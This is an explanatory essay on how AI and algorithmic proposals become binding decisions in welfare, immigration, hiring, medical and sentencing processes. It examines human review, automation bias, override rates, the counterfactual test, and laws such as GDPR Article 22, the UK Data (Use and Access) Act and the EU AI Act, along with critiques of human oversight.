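# When AI proposals become official decisions: human review in disciplinary, administrative and medical processes

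## How a model's proposal becomes an official decision

Welfare agencies, immigration departments, health insurers, employers and universities make decisions that bind individual people, such as stopping a benefit, refusing to pay for a treatment or dismissing a worker. In many of these institutions, a computer model now processes the case before any employee does and suggests an outcome, called the *proposal*. A *reviewer* must then approve, change or reject it. The *sign-off* is the reviewer's formal approval, given with or without a real examination of the file. The *final decision* is the act that binds the person, regardless of who determined its content. It is an *adverse decision* if it takes something from the person or refuses them something.

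Some models only compare two databases or apply fixed rules. Others are statistical models trained on past cases, and the newest are large language models, which can suggest an outcome and write the decision letter. Institutions usually describe all of them as support for a human decision-maker. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a legal study of European migration and asylum systems, Palmiotto (2024) notes that governments fall back on this description when critics raise concerns about fundamental rights. The description matters legally because European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Whether it is accurate depends on what happens to the case at each step.

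### From selection to appeal

A benefits agency that penalises claimants for hiding income might select the file of a claimant with a part-time job. The model proposes a penalty, and a reviewer sees the proposal on a screen, considers it and signs. The agency then notifies the claimant, collects the money and hears any appeal. The outcome can become fixed at almost any of these steps before a person has examined the facts.

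No agency can check everyone, so it matters how it selects cases for review. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to risk-score almost a million claims a year for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group that obtained internal documents, said that analyses of this model and several pilot tools had found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness. A reviewer who treats every flagged file fairly cannot correct a skewed selection, because she never sees the files the model did not flag.

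From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office, which runs immigration, used a tool to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers gave the higher-risk applicants more scrutiny. The department defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (quoted in Palmiotto). Applicants of certain nationalities were nonetheless more likely to get a refusal and waited longer for it. This does not prove that the sorting caused the refusals, since the applications may have differed too. The Home Office dropped the tool before a court could hear a legal challenge to it.

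Selection can also do harm on its own. Another Home Office tool sorts couples who register to marry into green and red groups to detect sham marriages. A red result can lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days, all before anyone has decided that the marriage is false. Amnesty International (2026) wants governments to ban such risk profiling in high-stakes settings, even where people make the final decision. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) argue on legal grounds that automation early in a process can foreclose later outcomes despite human input at the end. They add that a process with adequate human input overall may still leave some people without any. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt wrote that perhaps their most significant point is that the law addresses only the last decision in the chain,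 when earlier automated decisions have already shaped the choices open to the person who makes it.

Once the agency has flagged a claimant, what happens to the proposal depends on what the file contains. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which falsely accused at least 20,000 people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Northern Express (2025) describes one of these accusations. A claimant named Martin had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income. Her employer reported her actual pay for each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS recorded fraud without any human review. A reviewer who had the pay slips would probably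 have seen the explanation quickly, but one who had only two unequal numbers and the word "fraud" might not have.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a civil servant had to check the case by hand when the tax authority's risk model flagged a parent. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the civil servant received no information about why the score was high. A reviewer in that position cannot test the model's reason, and can either search the whole file for something suspicious or trust the score.

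The way software displays a proposal can make it easier to accept than to reject, or the reverse. On a pre-filled form, agreeing may take a single click, while disagreeing means clearing the fields and typing. A Home Office tool called IPIC, which recommends immigration cases for particular decisions or enforcement action, has a similar imbalance. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained under freedom of information law, reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. In a reply quoted by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office says that the tool only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject inappropriate ones, and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. Both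 accounts can be true, because even without targets, officials with a backlog may have a reason to accept recommendations if doing so saves them from writing explanations.

A person then reviews the proposal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring part of this review as signal detection, in which the reviewer looks for cues that something has gone wrong and can miss them through lapses of attention, motivation or training. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it, distorts this search. Conversely, so does *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists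 read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience.

*Rubber-stamping*, or approving proposals without examining them, can happen without any psychological bias. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume.

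The value of a reviewer's sign-off depends partly on the *default outcome*, which is what happens to the case if nobody acts. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a "gate", where a decision takes effect only once the reviewer approves it, from a "switch", where it takes effect unless the reviewer intervenes, for instance within a fixed veto period. When reviewers are overworked, cases queue up under a gate, but penalties take effect under a switch. Michigan's system leaned heavily towards action by default. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), conflicting information about a claim could trigger a stop on payment and create a case that established an overpayment and, where applicable, fraud penalties. The system also sent out a questionnaire to resolve the conflict, but payment could be stopped before the answers arrived.

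After sign-off, the claimant can object only if she knows what has happened. According to Open Minds, the state auditor found that in 2014 the Michigan agency had not properly notified people whom MiDAS accused, so they could not appeal in time. In a settlement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) agreed to send fraud determinations by post as well as by email, and to continue delaying collection while an appeal was pending. The delay matters because once the agency has collected a penalty, the claimant has to get it back. Martin won a year and a half after the first letter, but she learned the details of the accusation only at the very end. A notice can also leave out the model. When Privacy International complained to the UK regulator about IPIC in August 2025, a representative of affected migrants said that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving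 reasons, and that there was no sign that the migrants knew of the tool.

### Scores, categories, recommendations and drafts

Proposals come in several forms, and each leaves the reviewer a different amount of work. A *score* is a number that rates the person or the case. In the admissions office studied in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the university attached no consequence to any score. A *category* places the person in a group, usually with consequences attached. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change a jobseeker's group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so,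 and that some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

A *recommendation* names the action to take, as IPIC does, and the reviewer answers yes or no. A *drafted decision* is the most complete form of proposal, a finished text that includes the outcome, the findings and the reasons. Language models have made such drafts easy to produce.

A reviewer who receives only a score still has to work out what it means for the claimant, choose a penalty and write a justification, which is hard to do without opening the file. A reviewer who receives a drafted decision only has to sign it if she agrees, but must write a replacement if she disagrees. Written reasons have also served as evidence that an official weighed the case. When a model writes them, they can look the same whether the official studied the file for an hour or never read it.

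Plausible reasons may also make a wrong proposal harder to reject. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning model. Incorrect recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. The experiment did not involve full letters written by a language model, so it applies to drafted decisions only by analogy.

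### The counterfactual test

Baum and Laux define a person's role by what would happen without that person. Someone is "in the loop" if the process could then produce no decision. A mandatory sign-off meets this condition however routine it has become, so someone who approves ten thousand penalties without reading them is in the loop. This means that she could have stopped each penalty, but it leaves open who determined what the penalties were.

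To tell whether the model's proposal or the reviewer determined an outcome, one has to ask whether the same reviewer would have decided differently on the same facts if the model had proposed something else. If the claimant would then have escaped her penalty, the proposal determined the outcome and the reviewer's signature only put it into effect. If the reviewer would have imposed the penalty anyway, the decision was the reviewer's, even though the model had proposed the same thing. Agreement between the reviewer and the model is therefore weak evidence of which one determined the outcome.

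An institution can estimate how much a model's score influences decisions by randomising which score officials see across many cases, although it can't observe how any single case would have gone with a different score. Lee and colleagues did this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two statistical models of similar accuracy and chose at random which model's score admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, usually one or two points apart. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often, but showing an applicant's more favourable score instead of the less favourable one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

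This evidence suggests that the officers made the decisions themselves, but it has limits. The data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but only about 4% of the applicants in question were admitted, so an effect just under that limit would still have mattered to them. The experiment also cannot show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. Finally, the university presented the score as a rough guide to where attention should go, never as a recommendation, so the result may not apply to a reviewer who receives "refuse" with three paragraphs of reasons.

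The test should also be applied to earlier stages, where the question is whether anyone would have opened the claimant's file if the model had not flagged her. Even if a reviewer judges every case she sees independently, the model can still determine who is at risk of a penalty.

### Override rates and caught errors

The test measures influence but not accuracy, so a reviewer who ignored the model and tossed a coin would pass it. Institutions more often report the *override rate*, the share of proposals that reviewers change or reject. Each change or rejection is an *override*. The override rate does not measure accuracy either.

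Suppose a model proposes 10,000 sanctions, of which 1,000 are wrong. Two reviewers each go through the whole set and overturn 500. One picks at random. Since a tenth of the sanctions are wrong, this reviewer catches about 50 errors and undoes about 450 correct sanctions. The other chooses after reading the files, catching 400 errors and undoing 100 correct sanctions.

| | Random reviewer | Selective reviewer |
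|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong sanctions caught | 50 | 400 |
| Correct sanctions undone | 450 | 100 |
| Wrong sanctions left standing | 950 | 600 |
| Total errors after review | 1,400 | 700 |

With no review there would have been 1,000 errors, so the random reviewer has made matters worse if both kinds of error count equally. But someone who thinks punishing an innocent claimant is more than nine times as bad as letting off a guilty one would still prefer the random reviewer to none.

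*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction by separating two losses, one from following the model too often or too rarely and the other from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, a perfect reviewer limited to 500 overrides would still leave 500 wrong sanctions in place. The selective reviewer leaves another 100 by choosing the wrong cases to override, and the random reviewer leaves another 450.

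They also measure reliance only where the person's own judgement differs from the model's:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final choice, $y^{AI}$ the model's recommendation and $y^{H}$ what the person would have chosen alone. Two reviewers can have the same override rate of 5% but very different reliance. One privately disagrees with 5% of proposals and overturns them all, which gives a reliance of zero. The other privately disagrees with half of the proposals but accepts 90% of those anyway, which gives a reliance of 90%. An agency that logs only final outcomes cannot distinguish these two reviewers. It also cannot distinguish the random reviewer from the selective one unless somebody re-examines a sample of the cases.

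There are four main views on how institutions should turn a model's proposal into a decision. The first is that a person must decide, because full automation threatens human dignity and lets officials abdicate responsibility. Palmiotto finds this rationale behind European law. The second, which Green defends in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), is that human sign-off protects little, since reviewers often override models in ways that make decisions worse. The third is that the model should decide wherever it does so better than a person. This view draws support from the many studies, noted by Guo and colleagues, in which people working with an AI system did worse than the system alone. The fourth, which the EDPS shares, is that institutions can design review to be meaningful if they give reviewers enough time, information and authority, and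 then audit how reviewers use them.

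## The view that a person must decide, and the laws built on it

Two of the main arguments for having a human make every adverse decision would hold even if models made fewer mistakes than officials. The first is that an institution that is about to penalise a person owes her someone who answers for the penalty. The second is that it owes her someone who will listen to her before imposing it. Another argument, about unusual facts, depends on accuracy.

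### What the arguments require of the reviewer

An agency that stops someone's benefit should be able to name the person responsible, since nobody can sue, discipline or shame a model. If responsibility only means liability, this argument does not require a reviewer, because the claimant can take the agency to court whether or not an employee signed the notice. A more demanding version is that the claimant should get the reasons for losing her benefit from someone who actually decided for those reasons, so the reviewer must have formed a view of the facts. One could check this by asking the reviewer the next day, without showing them the model's output, why the claimant lost her benefit. A reviewer who can only reply that the system flagged the case cannot answer for the decision, despite having signed it.

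Personal responsibility can also lead a reviewer to follow the model. The EDPS notes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A reviewer who rejects a correct proposal has to defend the mistake alone, while one who approves a wrong proposal can put part of the blame on the software. Protecting reviewers from liability might not help. Khan's (2026) survey of American legislation, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes a California bill that would shield healthcare workers when an AI system causes harm. Depending on its terms, the bill could make following the model even safer for workers, because those who wrongly override it may not have similar protection.

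The argument from dignity concerns how an institution treats the individual. An institution that relies on a statistical model judges a claimant by how similar people have behaved. She may object that she is not like them, and someone needs to hear that objection. The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that adjudication is distinctive because the affected party can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. This is meaningful only if the reviewer receives her account before deciding and can act on it. A reviewer who sees only a screen has not received her account. In other procedures, reviewers lack the power to act. When Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external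 advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Language models complicate this argument because, unlike a fixed scoring formula, they can process a claimant's letter and withdraw a proposal in response. A defender of human decisions can reply that the output has changed without anybody accepting that the claimant was right. Field studies won't settle whether that matters when the outcome is the same, because the question is philosophical. People who think it doesn't matter will conclude that the claimant's right to a hearing doesn't necessarily require a human to conduct it.

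The argument from unusual facts is more practical. A model works with recorded data, which may lack the fact that explains a case, as when Michigan's system had Martin's weekly figures but not her fortnightly pay dates. Reviewers must be able to find out what the model lacked, so they need the file, some time and a way to contact the claimant. The argument calls for a reviewer only in unusual cases, but these are hard to pick out. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no way to hand the case over. If so, somebody has to look at every case, at least briefly. Unlike the other two arguments, this one fails if reviewers introduce more errors than they catch.

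### From France's 1978 law to Article 22

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link official files on residents through a single identification number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Its Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgment of human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. Administrative and private decisions could use such a profile, but not as their only basis.

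The EU extended the weaker rule to all its member states in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In its 1990 memorandum on the first draft, the European Commission made the argument about being heard, saying that institutions might decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow" and leave her no way to influence the result. In 1992 the Commission added the argument about answerability, warning that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a machine's seemingly objective output and so abdicate responsibility. The drafters therefore foresaw rubber-stamping, but the directive covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that wording excludes a decision that an official signs after giving the machine's output too much weight.

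The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept the word "solely". Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

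European data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that human oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, an agency cannot avoid these rules by having someone click "approve", although a literal reading of the article would allow it. An EDPS briefing that offers no legal interpretation recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This alone does not prove that the decisions were automated, but under the presumption the police would have to show that they were not.

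### When a score is itself the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. When OQ asked SCHUFA for her data, the company told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. On that view, SCHUFA owed her no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

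The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" includes calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself a decision under Article 22, and the scoring company needs one of the article's exceptions. The Court of Justice also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so it binds organisations even if nobody complains.

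Having a bank employee at the end of the process therefore does not make up for the earlier automation. The judgment partly addresses Mireille Hildebrandt's complaint that the law covers only the last in a series of decisions.

The judges did not define "strongly". They relied on the German court's description of what lenders do, as a commentator noted on the legal scholarship website Verfassungsblog (2023). That description is only a rate of agreement, which is weak evidence of what determined the refusals. The phrase "determining role" suggests the counterfactual test, but the judgment does not explain how to prove that the test is met.

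It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies to an agency that runs its own model. The judges were worried about circumvention where three parties are involved, and an agency that owns the model can't claim not to know how it works. Such an agency could argue that its reviewer, not its model, makes the decision. The dispute would then again be about what the reviewer actually did.

Dutch judges have applied Article 22 to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects it to an €825 million fine on Uber. *Automated Recruitment*, a December 2026 article by the compliance vendor Privacy Track, reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, will focus its coordinated enforcement in 2027 on automated recruitment decisions. However, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending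 Article 22 to let organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that disagreement among governments had delayed a vote on the package containing this proposal.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can issue regulations specifying whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

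The new wording makes rubber-stamping easier to catch, but the consequences for decisions found to be fully automated are lighter. The law still bans full automation, with exceptions, for significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A separate ban covers decisions that rely on one newly created legal basis for processing data. Other significant decisions can be fully automated if the organisation informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the regulator describes this as a change from a prohibition to a right of challenge. Someone who believes a person must decide before the penalty takes effect will see this change as a retreat.

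Different bodies also face different tests under the same Act. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security if they promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, the restrictions cover only "entirely automated" decisions, where nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. The restrictions would therefore not apply if an intelligence officer could have rejected a proposal but never looked at it, whereas a benefits decision made the same way would still be restricted.

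The ICO has applied the stricter test to hiring. The critical question, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*, is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design or configure the model is not enough, because that happens long before anyone considers a particular candidate.

The chapter is from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a report on more than 30 employers who talked to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions.

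Managers usually read the applications of high scorers and neglected the rest. In one case study, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. The same process can therefore produce a human decision for a successful candidate and a solely automated one for a rejected candidate. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

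The volume of applications explains much of this. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks, and employers buy the tool to avoid that work. Employers who believed they made no automated decisions had also not put the legal safeguards in place, though many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

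The study does not show how common the problem is, because the employers were volunteers, the ICO did not audit them, and the study does not report how many fell short. It also does not cover what happened to candidates. The finding is still worrying, because the problem occurred among employers willing to talk to a regulator, who are unlikely to be the most careless.

Some employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO holds that this is not a "decision" because the software enforces a fixed rule without evaluating anything. That reading is reasonable for most applicants, but it leaves less protection for someone with an unusual immigration status, who may not know which box to tick. The argument from unusual facts is meant to protect such people. The ICO's broader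 draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), went out for consultation in March and will inform a statutory code of practice.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Unlike the GDPR, which governs decisions about people, the EU's AI Act governs the AI systems themselves. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, education, public benefits, policing and migration. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it in any case, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, two competent people must separately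 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and migration authorities.

These requirements concern what an overseer *can* do. Article 14 does not oblige the overseer to open any particular file, so a system could comply even if its overseer approves everything. Being aware of automation bias may not prevent the bias, just as experience did not protect the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions.

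The institutions that use the systems have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 26 does not mention giving overseers time or access to the case file, unless "support" covers both.

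None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring, benefits and the other uses above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date must follow these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore buy a screening tool in 2027 and use it indefinitely without meeting Article 14, as long as its design didn't change significantly. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the rejections.

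### A sentencing score in Wisconsin

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. The best-known American ruling on the subject is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a constitutional challenge. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that the use of the scores denied him due process because the tool's maker kept its method secret, the scores described groups rather than him, and the tool took his sex into account.

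The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider the scores when assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but not as the deciding factor. They must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the scores rest on group data and that some studies have questioned whether they disproportionately label minority offenders as higher risk.

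Loomis's sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the court accepted this. In effect, the court applied the counterfactual test by relying on the judge's own word, which is weak evidence. A judge who has seen a score can't rerun the hearing without it, and has a reason to defend the sentence. The duty to state other factors doesn't help much either, because a judge can nearly always cite the offence and the criminal record, whether or not the score changed the sentence.

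### Four American wordings applied to one case

American legislatures have since written many rules of their own, mostly one sector at a time. A 2025 Virginia law requires "human involvement" in important criminal justice decisions, and several states now restrict the use of AI to deny medical coverage. Khan finds that the wording varies widely, from bans on relying "solely" on AI to requirements for a human "final" decision-maker or for "meaningful review". Some bills drop the duty to disclose AI use if a person has reviewed the output in any way. Khan says this can turn a cursory review into an escape clause.

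A rule that a person must make the *final* decision determines who acts last. A ban on relying *solely* on the model requires that something else also enter the decision. A requirement for *meaningful review* covers how the reviewer examined the case and whether they could change the outcome. A ban on relying *primarily* on the model limits how much weight the model can be given. New York City's rules on hiring software also address weight, requiring a bias audit if, among other things, an employer weights the software's score more heavily than any other criterion.

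Suppose a model proposes a fraud penalty for the claimant with the part-time job. The file contains the model's finding, a warning from the previous year and the claimant's letter explaining that her employer pays her every two weeks. The employer will send pay slips on request. Whether the penalty is lawful depends on the law's wording, read in its ordinary sense, and on what the reviewer does.

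| What the reviewer does before deciding | "Final" | "Meaningful review" | "Solely" | "Primarily" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without opening the file | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Relies mostly on the finding, notes the old warning, skips the letter | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Reads everything, finds the letter plausible, defers to the model | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
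| Obtains the pay slips and decides on them | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

Judges could read the words differently. A lenient judge might hold that any click by an employee means the agency did not rely "solely" on the model, which would make the penalty in the top row lawful under that wording too. A strict judge might hold that a reviewer who always defers to the model has not carried out a meaningful review.

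The hardest case is the reviewer who reads everything and then defers to the model. Most people would say she has done a review, but she would have let the claimant off if the model had cleared the claimant, so by the counterfactual test the model's proposal determined the outcome. Of the four terms, only "primarily" covers this case. It is also the hardest to enforce, because there is no record of how much weight a reviewer gives each piece of evidence, and she can always write that the old warning mattered more. And it forbids her to defer even when the model's finding is the best evidence available.

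Some newer bills avoid the problem by prescribing what the reviewer must do. California's SB 947 would make the people who review employment decisions compile their own evidence, and a Washington bill would require an independent human investigation before schools could discipline students based on algorithmic predictions. An inspector can check whether a reviewer asked for evidence, such as pay slips, much more easily than how much weight the reviewer gave it. Another California bill that Khan describes, on critical infrastructure, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version would also have prohibited performance metrics that may pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations.

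## The view that human sign-off protects few people and hides responsibility

Laws on human review assume that reviewers with enough authority will catch a model's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines that assumption in 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress the official's discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and Green found that most of the research suggests it does not. He concludes that these policies help governments adopt systems they should not use, and let agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when the systems do harm.

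### Why reviewers might miss the errors

Green thinks that even a conscientious reviewer will struggle to check a model's predictions. Agencies usually adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, especially if the reviewer can't see how the model reached it.

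The usual remedies have had limited success. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Reviewers may also get worse with practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) writes that in his own research, people relied increasingly on systems that gave direct answers, which left them less able to detect even obvious errors. If the same happens in government offices, a review process that works in a short trial could fail a year later.

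The argument from unusual facts is one answer to Bainbridge's problem, because a reviewer who has seen Martin's pay slips doesn't need to predict fraud better than the model. Green doubts that people can reliably combine a model's advice with other considerations. He cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. But those experiments used simulated bail and sentencing decisions, which required people to balance competing aims. Noticing that a pay slip explains a mismatch is a different task, so the experiments are weak evidence about it.

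Another objection is that judges often depart from risk scores, which suggests they are not rubber-stamping them. Green agrees that judges do this but argues that they depart from the wrong scores, so a high override rate would not answer his criticism. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. He also mentions a counterexample, a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many erroneous scores.

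### How the promise of review can justify a system

Even if reviewers can't catch a tool's errors, the promise that they will can persuade legislators, courts and the public to accept it. Allegheny County defended its tool by saying it would have few unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics raised concerns. Green finds the same contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. A risk score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, yet the court upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had not changed it. Green argues that an agency that needs frequent overrides to make a model acceptable should fix the model or stop using it.

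Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in online registers, which show how they use the promise of human review. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of a Dutch city, to which they gave a fictitious name. The eight participants came from the city's staff, ombudsman offices and civil society groups. The study centred on Avola, a tool that applies the written rules of welfare law to an applicant's data and advises caseworkers on whether the applicant is eligible. It is neither a statistical model nor a language model. According to the register, Avola makes no decisions and the caseworker has the final say.

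A legal adviser from a civil society group pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers use that final say. They may be short of time, and disagreeing with Avola may mean writing a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. The register also disclosed that the city had assessed the tool's effect on fundamental rights, but not the assessment itself. When the researchers obtained it, they found that the city did not track error metrics. Officials had written that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, which the city could not know without counting them.

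The researchers found no evidence of rights violations, and their scenario of a caseworker approving a wrongful refusal is hypothetical. The study therefore shows that the city had little evidence for its reassurance, but it doesn't show that the reassurance was false. Avola may well be accurate, since it applies fixed rules that legal experts have checked.

Other Dutch municipalities make the same promise in almost the same words. According to Rotterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, the professional always makes the decision, although wrong advice from the tool, Avola, may lead an employee to refuse benefits. Rotterdam began using Avola in June 2022 but scheduled its human rights assessment for the second quarter of 2024. In the Leiden region's entry, *Assess assistance application*, the risk management field contains one sentence: "An employee always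 checks the advice given by the algorithm." This is close to what Green describes, where human review takes the place of evidence about the tool.

### The caseworker as a crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the relevant tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter whose blockage began the accident.

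Elish argues that such operators, even if they made mistakes, had less control than the blame implied, and that the design of the system can make this mismatch almost inevitable. Her example is aircraft autopilots. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

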